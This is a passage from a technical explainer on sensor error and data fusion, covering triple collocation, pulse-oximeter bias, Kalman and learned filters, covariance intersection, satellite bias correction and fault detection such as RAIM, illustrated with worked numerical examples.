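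A correction can also improve one measure of quality and worsen another. *Characterizing Particulate Matter Impacts of Smoke From 2022 to 2023 Agricultural Burning* reports a two-week test in Colorado in which the EPA formula cut the average difference from a reference monitor from 3.62 to 2.03 µg/m³ but lowered the correlation with the monitor from 0.85 to 0.64. The humidity term is the likely cause of the lower correlation, because multiplying all the readings by a positive constant and adding another constant cannot change a correlation. A controller that responds to changes might have done better with the raw readings, which followed the monitor's ups and downs more closely.

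### Three sources and no reference

Often there is no reference instrument to stand next to. Triple collocation, a method that the Dutch meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced in 1998 for ocean winds, estimates the errors of three imperfect sources from how they vary together. Suppose that sources x, y and z all measure a quantity t, each with its own scale, offset and independent noise. The error variance of x is then:

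σx² = Var(x) − Cov(x,y)·Cov(x,z)/Cov(y,z)

Var(x) is the variance of x, and Cov(x,y) is the covariance of x and y, which measures how much they vary together. If the noise in each source is independent of t and of the other sources' noise, any two sources covary only because both follow t. With scale errors ax, ay and az, Cov(x,y) is ax·ay·Var(t), Cov(x,z) is ax·az·Var(t) and Cov(y,z) is ay·az·Var(t). Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives ax²·Var(t), the part of x's variance that comes from real changes. Subtracting this from Var(x) gives the variance of the noise in x.

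Suppose three outdoor thermometers measure a temperature whose true variance is 9. Thermometer x has an error variance of 1, y has 4 and z has 0.25. Thermometer y also exaggerates every change by 10%. Over a long record, Var(x) is 9 + 1 = 10, Cov(x,y) is 9.9, Cov(x,z) is 9 and Cov(y,z) is 9.9. The formula gives 10 − 9.9 × 9/9.9 = 1, the correct error variance for x, even though nobody knew the true temperature or that y was exaggerating.

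Now suppose the afternoon sun warms the housings of x and y, so that their errors have a covariance of 0.9. Cov(x,y) rises to 10.8, and the estimates change as follows.

| Thermometer | True error variance | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if x and y share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| y | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The best thermometer now appears to be more than five times as noisy as x, because the method treats whatever x and y have in common as real temperature. A system that weighted the thermometers by these estimates would give the most weight to the wrong one. If the shared covariance were 1.2, the estimate for x would be −0.09. A variance can't be negative, so that estimate would at least reveal a problem, whereas 0.18 looks like a good result.

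This method therefore works poorly with sensors of the same model. Three PurpleAir devices on one roof would all read too high on damp days, and the calculation would treat their shared error as real pollution. It would work better with three sensors that use different physical principles and get their data by separate routes.

The method can't detect a constant bias either, because adding 5 °C to every reading changes no variance or covariance. Triple collocation is useful for estimating noise, but someone still has to check the bias against a reference. Estimating the noise also takes a lot of data. With 100 independent sets of readings from the thermometers above, the estimate for z would typically be off by about 0.2, almost as much as the true value of 0.25.

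### Accurate on average, wrong for some patients

A sensor can agree with a good reference in testing and still be unreliable for some of the people it measures. A pulse oximeter, for example, shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It converts the ratio of absorbed red to infrared light into that percentage using a curve that the manufacturer derived from healthy volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so the curve may not fit people with darker skin if few of them took part.

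*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples, which measure oxygen saturation directly. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed an apparently acceptable 92–96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a larger set of intensive-care patients from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour, and it could not show how much of the difference came from pigment.

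Fawzy and colleagues (2022) later linked the error to treatment in patients with Covid-19. Oxygen saturation below a fixed threshold was a criterion for certain drugs, so even a small overestimate could affect who got them. Oximeters overestimated saturation by about one percentage point more in Black patients than in white patients, and doctors took longer to recognise that Black patients were eligible for treatment.

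Averaging the errors helped to hide the problem. Under its 2013 guidance, the FDA accepted tests on as few as ten volunteers, as long as at least two, or 15% if that was more, had dark skin. It expected a typical fingertip device to have a root-mean-square error of at most 3 percentage points across all volunteers. If that error is 2 points for 85% of the measurements and 4 points for the other 15%, the overall error is √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 16) = 2.4 points. The device passes, although it would fail if tested only on the second group.

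In January 2025, the FDA proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and compare performance across those tones. It has also advised doctors to treat an oximeter reading as an estimate and, where possible, to rely on trends instead of fixed cut-offs. An error that stays constant in one patient doesn't affect the trend, but it can put a reading on the wrong side of a cut-off. The same problem affects a learned model that receives only the oximeter's percentage, and training on more such readings won't help unless some are paired with arterial measurements.

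### Why a data-quality score is not a measurement of accuracy

Some systems compute a quality or trust score for each source from properties such as missing values, delays and noise, and use it to accept or reject the source's data. A score is attractive for an unverified source because it needs little outside information. The best evidence for this approach comes from Byabazaire and colleagues. They added noise to sensor data and found that a model's prediction error rose as their score fell, with a correlation of −0.95, according to *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026).

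The result proves less than it seems to, because the added noise both worsened the predictions and lowered the score, which was built from measures of data quality. Almost any score that responds to noise would do well in such a test. For example, if a score starts at 100 and loses 15 points for each degree of noise in a thermometer, and a model's error is √(1 + σ²) °C when the noise is σ, the correlation between score and error is −0.999 for σ from 1 to 5.

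A thermometer with a noise of 1 °C and a bias of 5 °C scores 85, the best of all, but when the same model uses its readings, the model's error rises to about 5.2 °C, slightly worse than at the highest noise level. A fairer test would include biased, drifting and stuck sensors, and would compare the score with errors that the experimenters had not created by varying the quantities the score measures. The correlation also doesn't give the size of the error at a given score, which a controller would need.

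Other scores have weaker support. Gopinath and colleagues describe a score for food-supply records whose formula nobody had validated end to end, and a power company's score whose thresholds nobody had calibrated with data. Adams, Beling and colleagues note in *Model-Based Trust Assessment for Internet of Things Networks* that most methods assume readings follow a bell curve with a fixed average and spread, and that many base the score on how far readings depart from that pattern. Such a score would fall when a working thermometer recorded a real fire and stay high for a sensor with a constant bias. These scores can help find missing, late or erratic data, but a high score is no reason to assume that a sensor's error is small.

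### Defaults for a source of unknown quality

If a system has to use a sensor before anyone has tested it, its designers should assume an error much wider than the data sheet suggests. No general rule gives the right width, but the PurpleAir results show how wide it may need to be. The raw readings had a typical error of 8 µg/m³ when the average concentration was 9 µg/m³. Designers should also record the possible bias separately from the noise. Otherwise the software may average 1,000 readings and treat the result as accurate, even though averaging does not remove bias.

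An untested sensor should have limited control over the system. It can reasonably trigger an alarm, trigger a second measurement or slow a pump, because a mistake in those cases usually causes a delay. It should not be able to silence another alarm, increase a drug dose or override a pilot by itself. The Texas City refinery's safety review did the opposite when it used an unreliable level transmitter as a reason to rule out overfilling.

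Designers should narrow the assumed error only after comparing the sensor with a reference or with sources whose errors are independent of the sensor's. Months of plausible readings do not justify narrowing it, and neither does a high quality score. The number of comparisons needed depends on how rare a failure must be. If n independent comparisons all fall within the permitted error, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 60 such comparisons, the rate could still be as high as 5%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Sixty readings from one calm afternoon are not independent and provide little evidence of the sensor's accuracy in winter or heavy smoke.

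The extra trust should apply only to the range and conditions that the comparisons covered, and it should expire. A gas sensor whose gain can change by 5% a year needs a new comparison before the change exceeds what the system can tolerate. After a repair, a hard knock or a firmware update, the sensor should go back to the wide default until someone retests it.

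## Combining sources of unequal quality

Engineers who know the error variance of each sensor can combine readings from several sensors into one estimate that is more accurate than any single reading. The standard formulas assume that the stated variances are correct, that the sensors' errors are independent and that no sensor is biased. When one of these assumptions is false, the combined estimate can be worse than its best input, and the calculated uncertainty does not reflect this.

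### Inverse-variance weighting

Suppose that two sensors in a car, A and B, measure the distance to the car ahead. The simplest way to fuse them is a weighted average, w·zA + (1 − w)·zB. If the errors are independent, its variance is:

V = w²·σA² + (1 − w)²·σB²

The best weight minimizes V. Setting the derivative, 2w·σA² − 2(1 − w)·σB², to zero gives w = σB²/(σA² + σB²). Each sensor's weight is therefore proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance. Substituting this weight into the formula gives 1/V = 1/σA² + 1/σB².

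If both sensors have a standard deviation of 1 m, each gets a weight of one half, V is 0.5 and the fused estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71 m. Suppose B's specification gives 1 m but its noise is really 5 m. The software still averages the two readings equally and still reports 0.71 m. The true variance is (1 + 25)/4 = 6.5, so the true standard deviation is 2.55 m, and the car would get a more accurate estimate from A alone. The table shows this case and several others.

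| B's real error | Weights of A and B | Reported standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m noise, as specified | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| 5 m noise | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 m | 2.55 m |
| 5 m noise, known to the designer | 0.96 and 0.04 | 0.98 m | 0.98 m |
| 1 m noise, but the designer assumes 5 m | 0.96 and 0.04 | 0.98 m | 0.96 m |
| 1 m noise and a 4 m bias | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 m | 2.12 m |
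| 1 m noise with a correlation of 0.9 with A's | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 m | 0.97 m |

Adding a sensor B with 5 m of noise to A reduces the error by only 2 cm with the correct weights, but increases it by 1.55 m with equal weights. Equal weighting beats A alone only if B's noise is below √3, or 1.73 m. Overestimating a sensor's error does much less harm. If a designer assumes 5 m for a sensor that has 1 m, the typical error is 0.96 m instead of 0.71 m, and the reported error is slightly too high. This is another reason to give untested sensors a large default error.

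With a 4 m bias in B, the fused distance is 2 m too long on average, but the software still reports 0.71 m.

Correlated errors make the second sensor less useful. If two sensors each have a typical error of 1 m and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/4 = 0.95 m², compared with 0.5 m² if the errors were independent. Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. The average of 100 would have a typical error of 0.95 m, but software that assumed independence would report 0.1 m.

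### The Kalman filter

The distance to a moving car changes between readings, so software cannot simply average old readings with new ones. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, first moves the old estimate forward in time and then combines it with the new reading by inverse-variance weighting. For a single quantity, each cycle has four steps:

1. Predict the new value from the old estimate and the expected change, and add Q to the variance P.
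2. Compute the innovation, y = z − prediction.
3. Compute the gain, K = P/(P + R).
4. Add K·y to the prediction, and multiply P by (1 − K).

P is the variance of the error in the filter's own estimate, and R is the variance of the sensor's error. Q, the process noise, allows for changes that the prediction leaves out, such as sudden braking. The gain, K, is the weight that inverse-variance weighting would give the reading if the prediction were a second sensor with variance P. When the prediction is poor and the sensor is good, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading.

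Suppose the last estimate of the gap was 60 m with a variance of 0.75, the gap should have closed by 1 m since then, and the process noise variance Q is 0.25. The predicted gap is 59 m, and its variance P is 1. Sensor A, whose noise variance R is 1, reads 59.6 m. The innovation is 0.6 m and the gain K is 0.5, so the estimate becomes 59.3 m and P falls to 0.5.

Sensor B reads 64.3 m at the same moment, an innovation of 5 m. If the software uses the specified R of 1, K is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, and the estimate jumps to 61.0 m with a reported standard deviation of 0.58 m. With the true R of 25, K is 0.02 and the estimate moves to 59.4 m. Over many such updates, the filter with the wrong R would have a typical error of 1.73 m after each reading from B, three times the reported standard deviation.

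In this basic form of the filter, P depends on Q and R but not on the readings, so it shrinks by the same amount whether the readings agree with the predictions or contradict them. An understated Q is also dangerous. If Q is zero and R is constant, K falls to 1/n after n readings. The hundredth reading then moves the estimate by only 1% of the innovation, so the filter would barely respond if the car ahead braked.

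Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) state in *Recursive KalmanNet* that the Kalman filter is optimal only if the system is linear and the noise is independent from one moment to the next and follows a bell curve of known variance. They note that satellite positioning rarely meets these conditions, because atmospheric errors persist and signal quality differs between cities and open country. Engineers often compensate by setting R relatively high. Variants such as the unscented Kalman filter handle non-linear systems, but they also need Q and R.

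Fixed noise settings can be badly wrong on real data. In *Unscented KalmanNet*, Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026) ran an unscented Kalman filter on recordings of 11 indoor drone flights. The region that should have contained the drone's true position and velocity 95% of the time contained them 2.8% of the time. The filter used the same accelerometer to predict motion and to produce velocity readings, so the two could share errors that the filter treated as independent. Better values for the noise covariances Q and R might have raised the coverage, but they would not have removed this dependence.

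### When nobody knows the correlation

Errors can also become correlated when systems exchange estimates. Suppose car 1 sends its estimate of a cyclist's position to car 2, which fuses it with its own estimate and sends the result back. If car 1 then fuses that result with its original estimate as though the two were independent, it counts its own readings twice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives decentralised networks and reused maps as typical cases, and notes that treating such estimates as independent makes the result overconfident.

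Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this problem, covariance intersection, in 1997. For estimates xA and xB with variances PA and PB, it computes:

1/P = ω/PA + (1 − ω)/PB

x = P·(ω·xA/PA + (1 − ω)·xB/PB)

The software picks the value of ω between 0 and 1 that makes P smallest. Without the ω terms, the equations would be ordinary inverse-variance weighting. Because ω and 1 − ω sum to 1, the method never adds the full information from both sources. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) shows that fusing two estimates, each with a variance of 1, gives a variance of 1, so the reported precision does not improve.

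When estimates of a single quantity have unequal variances, giving all the weight to the better one yields the smallest P. The method is more useful for positions in two or three dimensions, where P becomes a matrix. Suppose a radar locates a car with a variance of 1 m² along the line of sight and 25 m² across it, and a camera locates it with a variance of 25 m² along that line and 1 m² across it. With ω at one half, 1/P is 0.5/1 + 0.5/25 = 0.52 in each direction, so the variance is 1.92 m² and the standard deviation is 1.39 m. If the errors were known to be independent, ordinary weighting would give a standard deviation of 0.98 m.

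Not knowing the correlation thus doubles the variance in this example. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this pessimism to the method treating all sources as totally correlated, which prevents it from using whatever independent information they contain. Measuring the correlation can recover some of the lost precision. With a measured correlation of 0.2, averaging two 1 m sensors could give a variance of 0.6 instead of 1.

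Covariance intersection guarantees that the reported variance is no smaller than the true one, however the inputs' errors are correlated. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), this guarantee holds only if each input's stated variance is at least as large as its true variance. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) also requires the inputs to be unbiased.

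Sensor B breaks the condition on variance. With a stated variance of 1 for both sensors and ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 1 m. The true standard deviation is 2.55 m if the errors are independent and 3 m if they are perfectly correlated. The method therefore protects against unknown correlation but not against an incorrectly specified variance.

### Estimating the noise from the innovations

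A filter can look for evidence of a false specification in its own innovations. If P and R are right, the squared innovations average P + R, so y² − P is a rough estimate of R. For B's reading above, this gives 25 − 0.5 = 24.5, close to the true value of 25 and far from the specified 1. One reading could easily have given a very different answer, so the Sage-Husa filter, a common adaptive version of the Kalman filter, uses a running average:

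new R = (1 − d)·old R + d·(y² − P)

*Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (Majewski and Żugaj, 2026) explains the compromise in choosing d, which settles at 1 minus a "forgetting factor". With a forgetting factor of 0.95, d is 0.05. If B's noise suddenly rose from 1 m to 5 m, the filter's R would reach about 11 after ten readings and 24 after 60. A smaller forgetting factor would make R adapt faster, but a few unusual readings could then change it drastically.

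The estimate can also turn negative, which is impossible for a variance. For example, an innovation of 0.3 m with a P of 0.5 gives 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41. Majewski and Żugaj note that negative estimates occur frequently in practice, and that designers have to impose limits such as a minimum variance.

A harder problem is telling whether a large innovation comes from a noisy sensor or from a car ahead that has braked harder than predicted. If the filter treats the braking as noise, it raises R and gives the readings less weight just when its predictions are wrong. If B is the only sensor and has a bias of +4 m, the estimate also settles 4 m too long, and the innovations look normal. With both sensors, the outcome depends on which one dominates the estimate. If A does, B's bias raises B's R to about 1 + 16 = 17, and B loses most of its influence. If B dominates, perhaps because it reports more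 often, the filter raises A's R and discounts the accurate sensor.

Road data show how misleading innovations can be. In *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026) tested OAFuser, a tracker that estimates both Q and R as it runs. On recordings from Delft, its position innovations fell within the expected range 79% of the time, against an ideal of 90%, but its actual position errors did so only 33% of the time. The tracker's predictions therefore matched its sensor measurements fairly well, while its position errors were much larger than its estimated uncertainty implied. On nuScenes, a more varied dataset from Boston and Singapore, its average error in forward distance was 6.4 m, against 4.4 m for an unscented Kalman tracker. Mehrfard and colleagues had not tuned either tracker intensively, so these figures do not show the best that adaptation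 can do.

### Limiting the pull of outliers

Some sensors are usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. A Kalman filter handles this badly because it minimises squared errors, so a reading ten times further from the estimate shifts it ten times as much. In 1964, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss function that grows with the square of the error up to a threshold and linearly beyond it, which limits how much any one reading can shift the estimate.

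A filter can do this simply by capping the innovation. In the example, with the specified R of 1, innovations should have a standard deviation of √(0.5 + 1) = 1.22 m. A threshold of 1.5 standard deviations caps them at 1.84 m. B's innovation of 5 m then moves the estimate to 59.9 m, a change of 0.33 × 1.84 = 0.61 m instead of 1.67 m. Other loss functions go further and reduce the influence of very distant readings, and a filter can also reject such readings outright.

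The cap suits a sensor that is rarely wrong. B is wrong by several metres most of the time, so it would keep moving the estimate in capped steps. A steady bias of 1.5 m would usually stay below the threshold, so the cap would not reduce its effect. The cap also delays the correction when the sensor is right and the prediction is wrong. If another car cuts in and the gap shrinks by 20 m, the capped filter's first update moves the estimate only 0.61 m towards the new distance.

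### Estimating the bias as well

A filter can treat a sensor's bias as another unknown and estimate it along with the distance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls this state augmentation. If A is unbiased and B has a constant bias b, the difference between their readings, zB − zA, equals b plus noise. Suppose A and B each have 1 m of noise and B has a bias of 4 m. Each difference then has a variance of 2 m², so averaging 100 pairs with independent noise gives the bias with a standard error of √(2/100) = 0.14 m. The filter can subtract this estimate from B's readings and treat B as an unbiased sensor with 1 m of noise. If the bias drifts, adding a small process noise for b lets the estimate follow it.

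The bias must be observable, meaning that different biases must produce different readings. Klymenko's proof about single streams shows that B's readings alone cannot meet this condition. If both sensors may be biased, their readings reveal only the difference between the two biases.

To get around this, a designer has to declare one source unbiased, and the declaration may be wrong. Suppose the designer declares A unbiased, but A reads 4 m too long and B has no bias. The filter then adds 4 m to every reading from B to match A. The fused distance is now 4 m off, whereas a plain average would have been 2 m off. The corrected readings from B also agree with those from A, which makes the error harder to notice.

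### Bias correction in weather forecasting

Weather centres have estimated biases this way for years, on a large scale. Satellites measure radiance, the strength of the radiation reaching them at particular wavelengths, and forecasters use it to infer temperature and humidity. In *Variational bias correction of radiance data in the ECMWF system*, Dee notes that the errors differ for every sensor and channel, and depend on the instrument's condition, including how well it is calibrated, and on the atmosphere below. Some of the error comes from the calculation that converts a modelled atmosphere into the radiance the satellite should measure, so even a perfect instrument would appear biased.

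The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used variational bias correction for all its satellite radiances since 2006. In every analysis cycle, typically 12 hours, the system compares observed radiances with values simulated from a short-range forecast and updates the corrections (ECMWF, 2020). *Bias correction of satellite radiance observations in the Met Office NWP system* (Taylor, 2019) describes the version that Britain's Met Office adopted in March 2016. The Met Office version models each bias as a weighted sum of predictors, such as properties of the atmosphere, and adjusts the weights as new data arrive.

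Correcting biases in satellite data is worthwhile because satellites cover the whole globe. In *The importance of the timing of anchor observations in 4D variational bias correction*, Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that satellite radiances have improved global forecasts more than any other type of observation, but that forecasters often have to remove significant biases from them first.

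The forecast model is part of the reference, and it has its own biases. Suppose the model is 1 °C too warm in some region. An accurate satellite then appears to read 1 °C too cold, the system adds 1 °C to its data, and the corrected data reproduce the model's error. McNally, Auligné and colleagues (2006), in *A variational approach to satellite bias correction*, warned that correcting observations for errors in the model would only reinforce those errors. Almost two decades later, Fowler and colleagues describe the same risk that model bias can contaminate the corrections and make forecasts worse.

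To limit the problem, the centres rely on anchor observations, which they treat as unbiased and leave uncorrected, like sensor A. *The Effective Use of Anchor Observations in VarBC* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2021) explains that these observations are what constrains the model's bias. ECMWF has also developed a version of bias correction that limits how far the corrections can drift. *Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation in the ECMWF 4D-Var system* reports that this version limited the drift while still removing differences between satellites. For ozone, it replaced the assumption that a few selected channels were unbiased with a weak limit on the corrections to all the channels.

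Forecasters can compare many kinds of instrument, have hours between forecast cycles, and can check each forecast against later observations. A car lacks these advantages, and if it brakes based on a biased distance estimate, it may have no chance to correct the error.

### Learned filters

Since 2021, researchers have tried to avoid specifying Q and R by training a neural network on recordings in which the true state is known. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) keeps the filter's prediction and update steps but replaces the formula for the gain with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs and learns how strongly to respond to each innovation. The original version did not calculate P, so it gave an estimate without an uncertainty.

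Early results on real road data were poor. In *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation*, Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) trained KalmanNet on about three million automotive radar measurements and compared it with a conventional filter that switches between several motion models. In two driving scenarios with precise reference positions, KalmanNet's errors were generally larger and more erratic, even though the conventional filter was untuned. The researchers concluded that KalmanNet was too unreliable for safety-critical use.

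Later versions added an uncertainty estimate. Mortada and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the part of P that depends on noise. They tested the result on a simulated object moving in a line, with noise that switched at random between two levels. At a middle setting, the mean squared error was about a fifth lower than that of a Kalman filter with one average value of R. Both filters' uncertainty estimates were accurate. A Kalman filter given the noise level of every reading cut the error by half, so in that test, information about the quality of each reading helped more than a learned gain.

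In the 2026 road tests, the learned filters were more accurate than the conventional unscented Kalman tracker. Mehrfard and colleagues gave radar, lidar and camera separate network modules so that the filter could learn each sensor's noise. Its average error in forward distance was 0.27 m on the Delft data and 2.1 m on nuScenes, compared with 0.74 m and 4.4 m for the Kalman tracker. A simpler KalmanNet reached 0.29 m and 2.3 m, so the new filter's additions account for little of the improvement. Proper tuning of the conventional tracker may also narrow the gap. Only about 60% of the new filter's position errors fell within the range that, by its own uncertainty estimates, should have contained 90% of them.

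Ko and Shafieezadeh tested how a learned gain handles false readings by simulating a radar tracking a turning target and corrupting 10% of the readings with large errors in distance and direction. The table gives the typical position error for normal and corrupted readings.

| Method | Normal readings | Corrupted readings |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone | 52 m | 355 m |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 90 m | 115 m |
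| KalmanNet | 53 m | 355 m |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74 m | 93 m |

KalmanNet had learned to follow the radar almost completely. This made it accurate on normal readings but left it with no protection against false ones, even though its training data contained the same kind of corruption. The ordinary filter stayed closer to its predictions, which made it less accurate on normal readings but limited the damage from false ones.

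Ko and Shafieezadeh's Unscented KalmanNet keeps the ordinary filter and uses one network to adjust the noise covariances Q and R and another to make a limited correction to the gain. They trained it with a loss function that reduces the influence of outlying innovations. On the drone flights, it lowered the average position error from 0.55 m to 0.43 m and raised the coverage of the 95% region from 2.8% to 91.2%. A version of KalmanNet that estimates its own uncertainty reached 53.9% coverage. They excluded each test flight from the training data, but all the flights came from one indoor dataset, and they added no sensor faults.

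A learned filter can also go wrong when conditions change after training. In *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out that KalmanNet cannot adapt by itself. They added a network that monitors the innovations and starts retraining when the filter seems to be failing, without needing to know the true state. Under changing noise, this version tracked better than the original and came close to conventional filters that were given information about the change. But they generated separate training data for each kind of change they tested, so their results don't show how the monitor would respond to a kind of fault missing from its training data.

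Majewski and Żugaj give the network a smaller role. It chooses only how quickly the Sage-Husa filter updates Q and R. The filter's own equations calculate everything else, and Q and R are kept within fixed limits. In their tests on simulated systems unlike those in the training data, this design kept working while purely data-driven filters diverged. The limits also let engineers calculate in advance the largest and smallest R the network can produce, which they cannot do for a network that sets the gain directly.

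## Checking readings before they are used

Before a system fuses a reading or passes it to a learned model, it can test whether the reading is plausible. The simplest tests need only one sensor and a line of code, and they catch crude faults such as a broken wire. To catch a wrong reading that looks ordinary, the system needs a second source of information, such as another sensor or a physical model. That requires extra money, computing time or training data.

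### Checks on a single sensor

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp: is the reading recent enough? | Delays, dropouts, data out of order | A late reading that the computer stamped on arrival |
| Unit: does the stated unit match the expected one? | Celsius sent to a program that expects Fahrenheit | Data with no unit or the wrong label |
| Range: is the value possible? | Broken wires, error codes such as −999, saturation | Any wrong value inside the range |
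| Rate of change: could the quantity move this fast? | Sudden jumps | Constant bias, slow drift |
| Stuck value: has the number stopped changing? | Frozen output | A dead sensing element whose electronics still add noise |

Range limits must accept every genuine value, so they also accept many false ones. The 26 degrees from the Lion Air vane and the 78% from the Texas City transmitter were possible values for those instruments. A range check also misses many unit errors. For example, a tank at 20 °C is at 68 °F, and a range check for a thermometer that covers −20 to 150 °C would accept either number.

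A rate limit has to allow for noise. If a thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of 0.28 °C, and a limit of 0.5 °C per reading would reject about 8% of readings from a working sensor at a constant temperature. The check triggers only once after a jump like the one on the Ethiopian aircraft, because the next wrong reading is close to the first. The software therefore has to keep the alarm on until other evidence shows that the sensor has recovered.

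The stuck-value check relies on noise to make healthy readings vary. If the same thermometer has a resolution of 0.1 °C, the chance of ten identical healthy readings in a row is below one in a million. With a resolution of 1 °C, a healthy thermometer might show the same number for hours, and the check would be useless. Processing the data before the check can cause the same problem. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, put irregular satellite data on a regular time grid by repeating the last value until a new one arrived. After this, a slow channel looks like a stuck one, so timestamp and stuck-value checks have to run on the raw data.

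### Comparing a reading with other quantities

Engineers can often calculate what a sensor should read from other measurements. They call this analytical redundancy, as opposed to the physical redundancy of a second identical sensor. The Texas City refinery had the data to do this. An alarm that sounded whenever the level reading fell while more liquid entered the tower than left it would have exposed the fault hours before the explosion.

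In a car, radar can check lidar in a similar way, because it measures the relative speed of the car ahead directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave. If the lidar shows the gap growing by 10 m in 100 seconds while the radar shows an average relative speed of zero, at least one of them is wrong. The lidar may have drifted, but a radar bias of 0.1 m/s would produce the same discrepancy.

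The calculation also needs a valid model. An estimate of the tower's level from its inflow and outflow would have to allow for the liquid expanding as it heated. If the model is crude, designers have to widen the permitted discrepancy, and smaller faults then go unnoticed.

### The innovation test

To decide how large a discrepancy is too large, software can compare it with the discrepancy that noise alone would produce. The innovation test divides the squared innovation y² by its expected variance S:

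q = y²/S

In a Kalman filter, S is P + R, the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor's noise. If both variances are right and the errors follow a bell curve, q has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then exceeds 6.63 for 1% of healthy readings and 10.83 for 0.1%.

The same test can also compare two sensors. Suppose A and B each have a specified standard deviation of 1 m and their readings differ by 4 m. The difference has an expected variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so q is 16/2 = 8. The pair fails the test at the 1% level and passes at the 0.1% level.

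At ten comparisons a second, the 1% threshold produces a false alarm about every 10 seconds, and the 0.1% threshold about every 100 seconds. But the stricter threshold misses more faults. If B has a constant bias of 4 m, a single comparison detects it 60% of the time with the 1% threshold (6.63) and 32% of the time with the 0.1% threshold (10.83).

The test depends on the specified variances. If B's noise is really 5 m, almost half the comparisons exceed 6.63, which shows a problem with the specification. If a designer instead assigns an untested B a default noise of 5 m, S becomes 26 and a 4 m difference gives a q of only 0.6. The readings fail only if they differ by more than 13 m. A large default error protects the fused estimate from a bad sensor, but it also makes the sensor's faults harder to detect.

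Rejecting every reading that fails can be dangerous, because the prediction may be wrong. In the simple filter from the previous section, with a sensor variance of 1 and a process noise variance of 0.25 per reading, S settles at about 1.64. If another car cuts in and the gap shrinks by 20 m, q jumps to 400/1.64 = 244, and the filter rejects a correct reading. Each rejection adds only 0.25 to S, so the filter would reject about 235 correct readings in a row, or 23 seconds of data at ten readings a second. Designers can avoid this by restarting the filter when several rejected readings agree with one another.

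### Finding the faulty sensor

Detecting a fault is a separate task from locating it, which engineers call fault isolation or identification. When A and B differ by 4 m, q is 8 whichever of them is wrong, but a third sensor can show which one it is. If A reads 60 m, B 64 m and C 60.3 m, all with 1 m of noise, B fails the 1% test against both of the others, while A and C agree. B is therefore probably faulty, unless A and C share a fault.

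A model's prediction can also serve as the third source, although a filter's prediction is based partly on earlier readings from the suspect sensors. Possenti and colleagues describe a method that instead uses the radar as a fault-free reference for diagnosing the camera and lidar. The method fails if the radar is faulty. They also point out that fusion can hide a degraded sensor by reducing its weight without identifying it. The estimate then stays accurate, but the loss of the system's backup goes unnoticed.

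### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation has used a more rigorous version of these checks for decades. A satellite-navigation receiver measures its distance to each satellite by timing the signal. It must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. With four satellites, a solution always fits the measurements exactly, so a false signal shifts the calculated position without leaving any discrepancy.

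With at least five satellites, a receiver can use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to check whether its distance measurements agree. It finds the position that best fits all the distances, divides each squared leftover error by its expected variance, and compares the sum of the results with a chi-square threshold. With six or more satellites, it can also leave out each one in turn to find the one whose removal makes the rest agree.

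A moderate error can pass the test and leave the position inaccurate, so RAIM also calculates a protection level. This is a distance that the position error should not exceed without an alarm, except with a stated small probability. To find it, RAIM works out how large a fault could be and still have a good chance of passing the test, then how far that fault would move the position.

For example, if sensors A and B each have 1 m of noise, the 0.1% test raises an alarm when they differ by more than 4.65 m. A bias in one sensor has to be about 9 m to have a 99.9% chance of setting off the alarm. That bias moves the average of the two by 4.5 m, and noise can add another 2.2 m at the same level of confidence, so the protection level is 6.7 m. Whatever the size of a fault in one sensor, the chance that the average is off by more than 6.7 m without an alarm is below 0.1%. The fused estimate's reported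 standard deviation is 0.71 m, which is correct only if neither sensor has a fault.

For an aircraft, the protection level depends on how the satellites are spread across the sky and on the assumed noise. It is large when the position relies heavily on one satellite whose signal is hard to check against the others. The receiver compares the protection level with an alert limit, which is 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) for a basic instrument approach. If the protection level is larger, the receiver warns the crew that it cannot confirm that the position is accurate enough, even if no signal is faulty. Receivers also use the protection level to set the integrity code that an aircraft broadcasts over ADS-B.

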